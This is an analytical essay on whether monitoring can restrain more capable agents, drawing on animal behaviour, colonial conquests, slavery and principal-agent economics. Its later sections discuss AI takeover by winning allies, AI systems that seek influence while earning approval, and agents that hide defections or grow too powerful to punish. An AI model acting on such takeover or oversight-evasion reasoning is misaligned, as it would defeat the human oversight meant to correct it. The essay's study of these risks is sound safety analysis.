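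In 2006, the biologists Tom Wenseleers and Francis Ratnieks compared the honeybee with several species of wasp. They found that fewer workers tried to lay eggs in species where nestmates destroyed a larger share of the workers' eggs. This comes close to isolating the effect of monitoring, because the workers' abilities are similar across species while the quality of the policing varies. The species also differ in other ways, so the pattern does not prove that policing alone stops workers from laying eggs. It also reflects evolution over many generations rather than individual insects weighing the risk of discovery.

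Worker policing tests monitoring among near equals. The worker that lays an egg and the worker that destroys it have much the same bodies, senses and brains, and the egg sits in a nest they both use. Worker policing therefore gives no reason to think that policing would work as well if the egg-layers were far cleverer than the police.

### A model of the end of rule by the strongest

Most great ape societies have coalitions, but these rarely make the societies equal. Weaker individuals can beat a stronger one by joining forces, yet they seldom end his rule altogether. In *Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution*, Gavrilets, Duenez-Guzman and Vose (2008) built a mathematical model to find out what would allow them to do so.

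The model describes a group whose members differ in fighting ability. In the simulations, each member's ability is a random number between 0 and 10, so in a group of 20 the strongest is usually about twice as strong as the average. Two members at a time get into a conflict. Each of the others notices it with a fixed probability, normally one half, and may then help one side.

Whether a bystander helps a contestant depends on *affinity*, a number for how much one member likes another. All affinities start at zero, where a bystander helps a given contestant only 5 per cent of the time. Affinity rises between members who win together and falls between members who fight on opposite sides, and these changes fade over time. The members of the model don't calculate what an alliance would be worth or want equality.

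The strength of a coalition is the average ability of its members multiplied by the square of their number. The chance that one side wins is its own strength divided by the combined strength of both sides. If a single fighter is *k* times as strong as each of *n* equal opponents, his chance of winning is therefore

*k* / (*k* + *n*²).

Someone twice as strong as everyone else beats a single opponent two times in three. Against two opponents he wins one time in three, and against five only about one time in fourteen.

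Gavrilets and colleagues found that alliances appeared suddenly. No alliances formed when group size, awareness of other members' conflicts, readiness to help or memory of past support was below some level. A small change in one of these was enough to produce at least one very strong alliance, whose members always supported each other. A member's success then depended mainly on his alliance and only weakly on his own strength.

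That did not necessarily make the group equal, since a large alliance could do well at everyone else's expense. Equality arose when the researchers added births and deaths and let newcomers inherit the friendships of a parent or role model. Members of larger alliances won more often and so had more heirs, who joined the same alliance. Within several generations, a single alliance could include the whole group, and its members had very similar success despite large differences in strength.

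The equality did not always last. In some simulations, the alliance held together while it still had at least one outsider to fight, then broke up through internal quarrels soon after it had absorbed everyone. The cycle then repeated.

The model shows only that selfish competition could have produced equality. Gavrilets and colleagues suggest that growing intelligence pushed early humans over the threshold by letting them live in larger groups, follow more of each other's quarrels and remember who had helped whom. They acknowledge that nobody has established whether apes and humans lie on opposite sides of that threshold. *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies* describes a separate model that also produces a sudden shift to equality, and criticises the earlier one for not linking affinities to language or other likely causes of the change.

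### Stronger rivals and hidden conduct

The bully in a hunting band is only somewhat stronger than his neighbours, and a male bonobo is only somewhat stronger than a female. The formula in Gavrilets and colleagues' model can also describe much larger differences. The table gives the strongest individual's chance of winning against equally able opponents who all join in.

| Opponents acting together | Twice as strong as each | 10 times as strong | 100 times as strong |
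|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 91% | 99% |
| 3 | 18% | 53% | 92% |
| 5 | 7% | 29% | 80% |
| 10 | 2% | 9% | 50% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 2% | 20% |

These figures are encouraging for the weaker side, since ten people have an even chance against someone a hundred times as strong as any of them. But the figures depend heavily on a rule from a classical theory of warfare, that a coalition's strength grows with the square of its size. If the members' strengths were added together instead, the coalition would need a hundred people for an even chance.

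The figures also depend on the opponents knowing about the conflict, so a strong individual can improve his odds by avoiding notice. Suppose that a man ten times as strong as anyone else in his band picks on one person, and that 20 others would take the victim's side if they noticed. If half of them notice, he faces 11 opponents and wins about 8 per cent of the time. If he picks his moment so that only one of them notices, he faces two opponents and wins 71 per cent of the time.

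In the simulations, bystanders are equally likely to notice a conflict whoever is involved, and all members have the same basic ability to attract help. But a cleverer individual might hide what he does and persuade some of his potential opponents to join him. We can learn little about such an individual from bonobos and hunting bands, because their strong members live among the others and can do little unseen. The Yaruro chief, who dealt with outsiders on his own account, may have had more chance to hide what he was doing, but his people found out.

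Humans lost much of this equality when the first civilisations arose. Gavrilets and colleagues speculate that direct control of weapons, information and food came to matter more than the number of people on each side. A ruler who controls the grain store can feed soldiers, so villagers who unite against him have to fight those soldiers too.

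## How have small groups ruled much larger ones?

In European empires, a few hundred or a few thousand outsiders sometimes came to rule millions. They usually had better weapons, and in the Americas they also brought new diseases, but local people did most of the fighting and much of the governing for them.

### The conquest of Mexico

In 1519, the Aztecs ruled several million people from Tenochtitlan, an island city of about 250,000 where Mexico City now stands. They left conquered rulers in place as long as those rulers paid tribute, and many of them resented the Aztecs. Hernán Cortés landed on the coast that spring with about 500 Spaniards.

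According to HistoryNet, Cortés marched inland in August with 300 of his men, 50 warriors from a friendly city, 200 porters and 17 horses. The Tlaxcalans, who had held out against the Aztecs for decades, attacked him. Within days, 50 of his men were dead, most of the rest were wounded, and food and ammunition were running low. The Tlaxcalans could have defeated him with a brief siege, but they offered him an alliance instead.

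Historians give several reasons why Tlaxcala allied with the Spanish. According to HistoryNet, the Aztecs had almost encircled Tlaxcala, and its leaders saw that Spanish guns and crossbows could break an enemy line for their own soldiers to pour through. *Burying the White Gods* (Townsend, 2003) gives more weight to fear, since Cortés had burned more than ten villages and the Tlaxcalans could not cope with a second powerful enemy. They also misjudged what they would get from the alliance. *Native conquistadors* (Carballo, 2021) explains that Mesoamerican conquerors took tribute and left local politics alone, whereas Spain was starting to rule its conquests directly.

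Cortés entered Tenochtitlan in November. He later wrote that he took the emperor Moctezuma prisoner within about a week and ruled through him for months. Townsend doubts this, because the Spaniards had one interpreter and depended on the city for every meal, and Cortés sent nobody news of the capture. She dates the arrest to April 1520, when a second Spanish force landed under Pánfilo de Narváez with orders to seize Cortés. Cortés went to the coast and won over Narváez's men, but the troops he had left in the city massacred people at a religious festival, and its residents revolted. The Spaniards fled on the night of 30 June. Between 400 and 600 of them died, along with at least 1,000 Tlaxcalans.

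Narváez's fleet had also brought smallpox. McCaa (1995), in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe*, traces it from the coast in April or May to Tenochtitlan in September or October, so the disease reached the city after the Aztecs had expelled the Spaniards. It killed Cuitlahuac, the emperor who had driven them out, eighty days into his reign. Smallpox also struck Tlaxcala, where it killed the ruler who had argued most forcefully for staying loyal to Cortés.

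In April 1521, Cortés counted just over 900 Spaniards, 86 of them on horseback, and 18 guns. The Spaniards made up less than 1 per cent of the army that besieged Tenochtitlan, according to *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (Oxford University Press, 2021), which implies a total of more than 90,000. Most of the attackers had been Aztec subjects. When the defenders captured and killed 68 Spaniards at the end of June, tens of thousands of these allies went home, but they came back in July. The city surrendered on 13 August, after what Luis, in *The Fall of Tenochtitlan*, calls a brutal 75-day siege.

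### What kept the allies on Cortés's side

Townsend argues that the Spaniards could not have won without allies, and that their technology allowed them to keep those allies. Armoured horsemen could burn a hostile village at little risk to themselves. Moctezuma offered a year's tax relief to towns that stayed loyal, but that was little compensation for facing cavalry. Ships bringing men and supplies mattered even more. Seven arrived in mid-1520 and three more early in 1521. In Cortés's account, the allies who had left the siege returned just after news of another ship, which had brought gunpowder and crossbows.

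The Aztecs could not make up the difference by capturing weapons. They took a cannon but sank it in the lake because they had neither the ammunition nor the training to use it.

The Aztecs knew a great deal about the Spaniards' movements. Moctezuma had the sea watched after the first Spanish ship appeared in 1517. When Cortés landed, court painters recorded his men, horses and boats, and messengers then reported on him from every town along his route. But Moctezuma could not easily act on this monitoring, because he could not rely on the coordination he needed. Townsend thinks he knew that a battle outside the capital would cost so many lives that his subjects would revolt, even if he won.

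Moctezuma's scouts could count the Spaniards, but they also could not tell him what power had sent them. He asked priests and sages to search their records for an explanation, and they found almost nothing. The Spaniards had printed books and a generation of experience in the Caribbean. The Aztecs were still unsure what to call the Spaniards in July 1520, when the artist Albrecht Dürer was admiring Aztec treasures that the Spaniards had sent to Brussels.

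### Pizarro in Peru

Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The emperor, Atahualpa, had just defeated his brother in a civil war. Pizarro said he came in peace, captured Atahualpa in an ambush at their meeting, and gave orders through him for months before killing him. CIDRAP's *Telltale DNA* reports that Pizarro also allied himself with factions that had opposed Atahualpa. The Spaniards relied on local soldiers too, and one captain marched north with thousands of Cañari warriors.

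The role of disease is less clear. PBS's *Guns Germs & Steel* presents a common account, in which smallpox had already killed Atahualpa's father and so set off the civil war. CIDRAP calls the evidence for this inconclusive. In 2026, researchers reported smallpox DNA from two people buried in northern Chile, but Archaeology's *Smallpox Virus Detected in Inca Remains Came from Europe* (2026) dates the remains to between 1492 and 1631. The discovery therefore confirms that the virus reached Inca lands, but not that it arrived before Pizarro.

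### Did modest advantages suffice?

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) used these conquests to argue that an AI system could take over without being stronger than the rest of the world combined. The conquistadors had a tiny share of the world's resources, knew little about the places they invaded and often fought one another. Their technology and cunning were better than their opponents', but "not that much better". His third example, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, set out to seize strategic ports around the Indian Ocean and had succeeded by 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers.

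Kokotajlo doubts that weapons alone explain the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru. He asks whether 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment and trained them to use it. He thinks the conquistadors also had better strategy and diplomacy, because they had practised on earlier victims. Pizarro consulted Cortés before his expedition, while the Incas had never heard what happened to the Aztecs.

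Critics objected that disease was the main reason the conquistadors won. PBS reports that it killed an estimated 90 per cent of Native Americans, and a society losing so many people can hardly organise its defence. Kokotajlo at first conceded that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos, but he withdrew the concession after reading three long histories. In *predictions questions about conquistadors*, he replied that smallpox struck Cortés's allies as well as his enemies, and that Cortés had ruled Mexico for months before it arrived. He put Cortés's chance of winning without the disease at more than 10 per cent, and possibly more than half. Disease also does not explain Albuquerque's success, since no plague helped him.

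The point about the allies is sound, but the claim that Cortés already ruled Mexico depends on the story that Townsend gives good reasons to reject. If she is right, the Spaniards were guests in the capital until their hosts expelled them, and they had not conquered anything close to the whole empire before smallpox came.

The 90 per cent figure covers the whole continent and many later epidemics, so it can't be applied to the siege either. McCaa thinks the 1520 outbreak killed fewer than half the people of central Mexico, though he rejects one historian's claim that it was mild. Losses on that scale would still have left Cortés's own men facing thousands of people each. Smallpox probably helped him more by killing leaders. Chiefs asked him to appoint successors to the dead, which let him choose whom he dealt with. The Spaniards lost before the epidemic reached Tenochtitlan and won after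 it, but they also gained ships and allies in between, so nobody can say how much of the change was due to disease.

Many historians now reject Kokotajlo's starting question of how a few Spaniards beat huge empires. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024) reviews eight recent books and calls the question misleading, since indigenous groups joined the Spaniards in large numbers for reasons of their own. The conquest of Mexico was largely a war between Mesoamericans, so it tells us little about whether a thousand men can overpower millions.

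This correction fits Kokotajlo's later account better than his first one. In a talk published as *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he described takeover as persuading people to obey you, with each victory bringing allies for the next. He has also suggested that an AI takeover might begin with one group of people using AI advisers to defeat another, and end with the advisers in charge.

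Tlaxcala supplied far more of the coalition's soldiers than the Spaniards did, but the Spaniards ended up ruling it, in large part because of their connection to Europe. Ten shiploads of men and supplies made a great difference to an army of 900, although Kokotajlo says that the conquests went ahead more or less without support from home. An AI system in Cortés's position would need a comparable source of reinforcements. The takeover was also slow. Campaigns in and around the former Aztec Empire continued for another 26 years, and the Spaniards did not fully control Peru until 1572.

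### A thousand officials in India

The East India Company, a British trading firm with its own army, won control of Bengal at the battle of Plassey in 1757. Its commander, Robert Clive, had about 3,000 men, roughly two-thirds of them Indian, against an army of perhaps 50,000. Much of that army stood by because one of its generals, Mir Jafar, had agreed to change sides in return for the throne of Bengal. In 1765, the Company obtained the right to collect Bengal's taxes. It could then use that money to pay Indian soldiers to conquer more of India.

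By 1901, about 1,000 members of the Indian Civil Service, nearly all of them British, administered provinces with some 230 million inhabitants, or one official for every 230,000 people. They could govern so many people only because Indian clerks, constables and village headmen did the daily work. More than 500 princes governed another 60 million people under British supervision. A prince kept his palace and most of his domestic powers, but he gave up his own foreign policy and accepted a British representative at his court to report on what he did.

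The East India Company had also taken over the runners, newswriters and spies of earlier Indian rulers. The historian C. A. Bayly argued in *Empire and Information* (1996) that British knowledge of Indian society was still patchy, and that this helps explain why officials failed to foresee the rebellion of 1857. The Company then had about five Indian soldiers for every European one. In May, soldiers of its Bengal army mutinied at Meerut and marched to Delhi, and the rebellion spread across much of northern India.

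The rebels could not spread the revolt to the whole army. A telegraph message from Delhi reached British officers in the Punjab, who disarmed the Indian regiments at Lahore before they could join in. The Company's armies in Madras and Bombay mostly stayed loyal, as did most of the princes, and Sikh and Gurkha soldiers helped the British retake Delhi.

Britain then reorganised the army to make another joint revolt harder. It raised the share of British soldiers to about a third, kept nearly all the artillery in British hands and recruited more heavily from groups that had sided with Britain. Charles Wood, the minister responsible for India, wanted regiments with rival loyalties, so that each would be willing to fire on the others. British rule lasted another ninety years, until Indian nationalists had built a movement that drew support across most of these divisions and a world war had exhausted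 Britain.

### Passes, patrols and informers

Slavery, which the letters to the *Guardian* cited against Hinton, needed closer monitoring than an empire because owners wanted to control what people did every hour of the day. In South Carolina, where enslaved people outnumbered white colonists by about two to one in 1740, the law required white men to take turns on patrol. They rode between plantations at night, broke up gatherings and searched cabins for weapons. Enslaved people needed a written pass to leave the plantation, and patrollers could whip anyone without one.

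These rules made monitoring easier. A patroller did not have to know what a traveller was planning, because being on the road without a pass was already an offence. After an uprising in 1739, the colony also made it illegal to teach enslaved people to write. Someone who could write could forge a pass or send a message to another plantation.

Owners also rewarded informers, which made large conspiracies dangerous to join. If each recruit has a 1 per cent chance of betraying a plot, a plot of ten people has about a 10 per cent chance of exposure, and a plot of 200 has about an 87 per cent chance. Yet rebels needed large numbers to win. In 1800, an enslaved blacksmith named Gabriel recruited men across several Virginia counties for an attack on Richmond. Two enslaved men told their owner on the day of the planned rising, the governor called out the militia, and the state hanged 26 people.

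### Why control failed in Saint-Domingue

In the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, the law forbade enslaved people with different owners to gather, by day or night, and a rural police force hunted runaways. Nearly half a million enslaved people lived there in 1789, with only about 30,000 white colonists and almost as many free people of colour, some of whom owned slaves.

In August 1791, about 200 enslaved men from some 100 plantations met in the north of Saint-Domingue to plan a rising. Many were coachmen or drivers, who supervised other enslaved workers. Their owners trusted them to keep order and let them travel, which also made them the people best placed to organise a revolt. The plot leaked when some conspirators set a fire too early and the authorities questioned them, but many planters would not believe the warnings. The rising began on 22 August, and within weeks the rebels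 had burned hundreds of plantations.

The rulers of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, could not unite against the enslaved people who rebelled in 1791. The French Revolution had divided the white colonists into hostile factions. Free people of colour, who had made up much of the rural police, were fighting the colonists for political rights. Several sides armed enslaved men, a risky policy, since slave soldiers had seized power in medieval Egypt. Spain, which held the rest of the island, supplied and recruited the rebels. Many of the rebels also knew how to fight. Most of the colony's enslaved adults had been born in Africa, and the historian John Thornton has argued that many had been soldiers in the wars of the Kongo kingdom.

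In 1793, a French commissioner in Saint-Domingue (now Haiti) needed the rebels' help against Spain and Britain, so he declared them free in the north of the colony. The government in Paris abolished slavery throughout the French empire the next year. Napoleon tried to regain full control in 1802 with an initial force of about 20,000 soldiers. The French invited the Black general Toussaint Louverture to a meeting, arrested him and shipped him to a prison in France.

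The French captured Louverture, much as Pizarro had captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa, but this did not give them control. Louverture's officers still commanded experienced troops, and they turned on the French after learning that France was restoring slavery in Guadeloupe. Disease had helped Pizarro, but yellow fever killed most of the French army. Haiti declared independence on 1 January 1804.

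### Who had the better tools?

These cases all fit the monitoring claim. The rulers were outnumbered, and there is no reason to think they were more intelligent than the people they ruled. Townsend traces the technical gap between Spaniards and Aztecs to the earlier start of full-time farming in Eurasia, which had nothing to do with intelligence. The British and the slaveholders stayed in power by watching their subjects and keeping them apart, and the planters of Saint-Domingue lost control when they were divided and the people they enslaved were organised.

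The history of small groups ruling larger ones is less encouraging for a weaker party that hopes to use the same methods. The side with better weapons or organisation was usually better at monitoring too, and it could often stop the other side from learning how. For example, slaveholders could write the passes that enslaved people had to carry, and they made it a crime to teach them to read or write.

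In Mexico and India, the side with the better tools had come from abroad. The people who let the newcomers in far outnumbered them and knew the country much better, and some believed they were using the foreigners to settle their own quarrels. Mir Jafar got his throne in Bengal, but the East India Company removed him three years later.

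## When does monitoring keep a more knowledgeable agent in line?

Mir Jafar and the Tlaxcalans worked with powerful newcomers to get a job done, and risked losing control of them. Anyone who hires an expert takes a much milder version of that risk. Economists call this the *principal-agent problem*, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent, who carries it out.

Suppose a woman hires a financial adviser to invest her inheritance. She wants the money to grow, and he wants a good income for little work. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) separates what she cannot see into hidden actions and hidden information. The adviser's choice of fund involves a hidden action, because she cannot tell whether he compared forty funds or picked the one that pays him the largest commission. His competence is hidden information,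 since only he knew how competent he was when she hired him. She could try to check his work, but *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that monitoring often takes the same specialised skill that the principal lacked when she hired the agent.

A principal can sometimes avoid watching an agent by paying for results. Rauba and colleagues give the example of a mine owner who cannot see how hard a miner works. A good find of gold is worth $2,000 and a poor one $500, and hard work raises the chance of a good find from one in three to two in three. A miner on a fixed wage has no reason to work hard, so the owner can expect only $1,000 before wages. With a $100 bonus for a good find, the miner works hard and the owner can expect about $1,433 after the bonus.

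The bonus works because effort raises the miner's expected pay from about $33 to about $67. If the effort costs him $33, the increase is just enough to make him willing, and he ends up about $33 better off than the minimum he would have accepted. Economists call this surplus an *agency rent*. The owner has to pay it because the miner's pay cannot fall below zero after a poor find.

Paying for results works badly when the results arrive late, depend on luck or are easy to fake. An adviser can take a risk that earns high returns for ten years and then ruins his client. To guard against that, the client has to check what he is doing and know how good her checks must be.

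### How likely does detection have to be?

Suppose that an agent can defect, meaning that it can do something the principal has forbidden, for its own benefit. If the principal misses it, the agent gains *G*. If she catches it in time, it loses that gain and also suffers a sanction that costs it *S*. With a chance of detection *p*, the agent's expected gain from defecting is

(1 − *p*)*G* − *pS*.

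An agent that cares only about this sum complies when the result is zero or less, which means when

*p* ≥ *G* / (*G* + *S*).

In the block of flats, the manager kept her €5,000 from padding the roof contract even if the owners dismissed her, so the chance of dismissal had to be one in eight to deter her. If the owners could also recover the money, a chance of one in nine would be enough.

The condition is easy to meet when the agent has much more to lose than to gain. If *G* is 1 and *S* is 9, the principal needs to catch only one defection in ten, but if *G* is 9 and *S* is 1, she needs to catch nine in ten. As *S* falls to zero, the share she needs to catch rises to 100 percent. *S* may be close to zero for an adviser who is about to disappear abroad, or for a general whose coup would remove the government that could punish him.

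As with the cleverer building manager, greater capability can raise *G* and lower *p*. It can also lower *S*. Suppose an ordinary adviser has a *G* of 1 and an *S* of 9, and his client would catch him 30 per cent of the time. A cleverer adviser might take three times as much. He might hide what he takes so well that she catches him half as often, or make himself so hard to replace that the sanction is only a third as severe.

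| What the cleverer adviser changes | *G* | *S* | Detection needed | Actual detection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 9 | 10% | 30% | Complies |
| Takes more | 3 | 9 | 25% | 30% | Complies |
| Hides better | 1 | 9 | 10% | 15% | Complies |
| Weakens the sanction | 1 | 3 | 25% | 30% | Complies |
| All of these | 3 | 3 | 50% | 15% | Defects |

The client's monitoring still prevents defection under any one of these changes, but any two together make defecting the agent's better option. A principal who has successfully managed slightly cleverer agents may therefore get little warning before her monitoring fails.

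An agent's greater capability can also help the principal. A famous surgeon has a large income and a reputation to lose, so *S* is higher for her than for a mediocre surgeon. A client whose adviser makes her rich can afford a better auditor. The outcome depends on whether the extra ability makes the agent value the relationship more or need the principal less.

The condition describes when monitoring deters defection, which is different from making defection impossible. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models an agreement between states to restrain AI development, and finds that a state can have good reason to comply even though a secret breakout would succeed about 68 per cent of the time. Similarly, an adviser whose client catches one defection in ten behaves because he has weighed the odds and could lose his career. An agent that misjudges the odds, or does not care about the sanction,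 will defect and usually succeed.

Enormous penalties may not make up for weak monitoring. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes the paradox of penalties, in which harsher penalties lead the principal to audit less but don't make the agent defect less. Suppose an audit costs the principal 1 and catching a defection saves her 20. Unless she has committed to auditing, she will audit only if she thinks the chance of defection is at least 5 per cent. If the agent defects less often than that, she stops auditing and the agent starts defecting again. They settle at a point where the agent defects 5 per cent of the time and she audits just often enough to make defection barely worthwhile. If the agent's gain from undetected defection, *G*, is 1, raising the penalty, *S*, from 9 to 99 lets her cut her audits from 10 per cent of cases to 1 per cent, but the agent defects as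 often as before. Halving the cost of an audit would halve the rate of defection. She could also do better by promising a fixed rate of audits in advance, provided the agent believes her.

### Paying enough to make the job worth keeping

An employer can raise *S* by paying more, since a worker with a well-paid job has more to lose. In the simplest case, the job lasts one period and the work costs the worker an effort *e*. If the employer catches him shirking, she dismisses him without pay. A worker who does the job gets the wage *w* minus *e*, and a shirker gets *w* with probability 1 − *p*. He therefore works when

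*w* − *e* ≥ (1 − *p*)*w*, or *w* ≥ *e*/*p*.

An employer who catches less shirking has to give the worker more of the proceeds. If *e* is 1, she must pay at least 2 when she catches half of all shirking, and at least 10 when she catches a tenth. A worker who would otherwise earn nothing would accept a wage of 1 for honest work, so his agency rent is 1 in the first case and 9 in the second.

Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, extended this reasoning to a whole labour market in which jobs continue until something ends them. In their model, workers do not shirk if the wage is at least

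*z* + *e* + *e*(*a* + *b* + *r*)/*q*,

where *z* is unemployment benefit, *q* is the rate at which employers catch shirkers, *a* is the rate at which unemployed people find work, *b* is the rate at which jobs end for other reasons, and *r* is the interest rate. The required wage rises as detection gets worse, as in the one-period case. It also rises when dismissed workers can find new jobs quickly. Suppose that there is no benefit, effort costs 1 a year, *b* and *r* add up to 0.25, and employers catch a shirker after a year on average. If finding a new job takes a year on average, the wage must be at least 2.25. If it takes a month, the wage must be 13.25.

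If dismissed workers could immediately find equally good jobs, no wage would be high enough to deter shirking. Shapiro and Stiglitz therefore conclude that some unemployment is unavoidable in a market where employers rely on the threat of dismissal. They also explain that although unemployed people would work for less, this competition does not eliminate the rents, because they cannot credibly promise not to shirk once hired.

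### Audits in Java and cameras in Rajasthan

Field experiments can change the monitoring while leaving the gap in ability roughly unchanged. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) did this in 608 Javanese villages that were about to surface a dirt road with government money. A typical village received about $8,800, and an elected team of villagers bought the materials and hired the labour. The government normally audited about 4 per cent of such projects. In randomly chosen subdistricts, officials told the villages before construction began that they would be audited and that the auditors would read out the results at a village meeting.

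Olken measured theft separately from the audits. Engineers dug holes in the finished roads to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel the builders had used. Surveyors collected local prices and asked villagers what wages the project had paid. Olken also built four short test roads to find out how much material normally goes missing without theft. He then compared the estimated cost of each village's road with what the village claimed to have spent.

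About 27.7 per cent of the money was missing in villages with the usual chance of an audit, compared with 19.2 per cent where an audit was certain. In most versions of the analysis the reduction is around eight percentage points, but in one it is below five and not statistically significant. The reduction seems to have come from the threat of an audit, because the final audits took place only after the engineers had measured the roads, and villages that had also had an earlier audit did no better than the rest.

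Nearly a fifth of the money still disappeared when an audit was certain, because an audit did not guarantee punishment. The auditors found fault with 90 per cent of the villages, but mostly for problems such as missing receipts, which do not prove theft, and prosecutions were rare. The audits had the largest effect where the village head faced an election within two years. Olken's estimates suggest that missing spending fell to about 6 per cent there. This fits the detection condition, since a politician has more to lose from an embarrassing public meeting just before an election.

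Some officials may also have switched to a kind of favouritism that the auditors did not look for. Relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road in audited villages than in other villages. Among all households, only 30 per cent had such work. Relatives may sometimes be the most reliable workers, but Olken found that they were also more likely to get the better-paid jobs.

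*Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2011) reports a test of a much simpler kind of monitoring in rural Rajasthan, where the charity Seva Mandir ran village schools with one teacher each. Before the experiment, teachers missed 44 per cent of school days. The charity gave cameras to the teachers in 57 randomly chosen schools. A pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day, and the camera stamped each picture with a date and time that the teacher could not alter. These teachers earned 500 rupees a month for up to ten days of attendance and 50 rupees for each further day. Teachers in 56 comparison schools earned a flat 1,000 rupees a month and heard the usual warnings that they could be dismissed for absence.

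Over 30 months, teacher absence averaged 21 per cent in the schools with cameras and 42 per cent in the others. Pupils' test scores also rose by 0.17 standard deviations, a modest but useful gain. The charity did not dismiss a single teacher during the experiment, so its warnings to the comparison group had little effect. When Duflo, Hanna and Ryan modelled the teachers' daily choices, they found that the pay incentive alone could explain the whole improvement. The cameras mattered because they gave the charity reliable records to base the pay on.

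In both experiments, the people checking did not need to know as much as the people they checked. Someone can count the children in a photograph without knowing how to teach, and can dig a hole in a road to measure the gravel without relying on the accounts. The results are encouraging for principals who can easily measure something that the agent cannot easily fake. They are less informative about tasks where only another expert could recognise bad work.

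### Who monitors the monitor?

A principal who cannot judge an expert's work can hire another expert to check it, but then she has to trust the checker. The Indian state of Gujarat ran into this problem with its pollution audits. Factories with high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The factories chose the auditors and paid them, on average, less than honest measurements would have cost.

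*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared auditors' readings with independent measurements at the same factories. The auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, while the independent teams found that 59 per cent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings lay just below the limit, low enough to show compliance without looking suspiciously good.

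The experiment put about half of 473 plants under new rules. The researchers assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. Auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant had complied. The plants they audited then cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest sites, where the regulator's penalties were harshest.

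Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully at the plants covered by the new ones, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest people. Because all the changes were introduced together, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues cannot say how much each contributed, but they argue that the changes depended on one another. For example, random checks would achieve little if a factory could still hire an auditor known to be lenient.

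Someone still had to trust the engineers who repeated the readings. They came from colleges that never audited these plants, so they had no customers to please. The chain of monitors can therefore stop at someone who has the necessary skill and little reason to lie. The economist David Rahman proposed another way to keep a monitor honest, which *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* also describes. The principal occasionally arranges a violation herself and checks whether the monitor reports it. This works only if the monitor cannot tell planted violations from real ones, which is harder to ensure when the monitor is smarter than the principal.

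### Does research on agency make an AI catastrophe unlikely?

Paul Christiano has described how people could gradually lose control of AI. In his scenario, AI systems become very good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as reported profits or a low number of complaints to the police. Over time, these measurements become worse indicators of what people wanted. Some systems also come to seek influence for its own sake and do whatever earns approval until they no longer need it.

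The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this is a story about agency failure, which economists have studied at length without finding anything so dire. He accepts that AI agents could earn rents, but he expects the rents to grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work, so that people and AI agents both gain as the agents improve. Economic models usually assume that agents are perfectly rational, and in that sense as clever as possible, yet the rents in these models are still modest. Hanson doubts that a twelve-year-old monarch who needs ministers would be worse off on average with more capable ones.

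Hanson is right that cleverness alone does not make an agent dangerous, but his argument assumes that nothing else changes as agents get cleverer. By his own account, agency problems get worse when agents can hide more of what they know and do, are harder to replace, or can coordinate easily. Greater capability could cause any of these changes. Models of perfectly rational agents also give them few options, often just to work or to shirk, which leaves them little room to use their intelligence.

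The example of the child monarch also depends on other people. A minister who robs a young king faces nobles, judges and rival ministers who are as able as he is. Even they cannot always protect the king. Edward V of England was twelve in 1483 when his uncle Richard, who was governing on his behalf, took the throne.

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined Hanson's argument in 2020 and concluded that the research offers little evidence for or against it. Christiano told them that his scenario did not require unusually large rents. AI agents could earn ordinary rents for years and later use them to gain influence or to fight. Models of agency measure how much an agent can extract from its job but not what it does with the proceeds, so they would not cover an employee who buys a gun with his wages and shoots his employer. People in this scenario could also be richer than ever while their share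 of influence over the future shrinks.

Carlier and Davidson also found that the standard models leave out much of what people fear about AI:

- They searched the research and asked several contract theorists, but found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent.
- Most models assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do. Russell imagines a machine that people ask to reverse the acidification of the oceans. It succeeds, but the chemical reaction it uses consumes a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. A model in which the principal has already thought of that reaction cannot tell us how likely such surprises are.
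- Most models assume that a court will enforce the contract. That may be reasonable for AI systems about as clever as people, or where other powerful systems do the enforcing, but not for a system that the police and army cannot constrain.

Hanson's defenders can reasonably answer the point about surprises by noting that employers are often unaware of what their staff could do, and that if this regularly led to disaster, economists would have noticed and modeled it. This is fair evidence about gaps as large as those between people, but it does not settle what would happen with a much larger gap, because no employer has experienced one.

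The problem of enforcement is harder to dismiss. MacLeod and Malcomson (1989) explain that agreements can survive without courts only while both sides want to carry them out. Carlier and Davidson doubt that such agreements would help with an AI system too powerful to punish, since it might do better by taking what it wanted or working with other AI systems. They accept that people would quickly stop using AI systems that broke their agreements. This is a safeguard only if people notice the breach while they can still manage without the systems.

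### Newer models of AI agents

Economists and computer scientists have since built models with AI agents in mind, but these only partly fill the gap. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) drops the usual assumption that both sides understand the world equally well, but it gives the principal the correct picture and the agent a mistaken one. This is the reverse of the case that worries people, in which the agent knows more.

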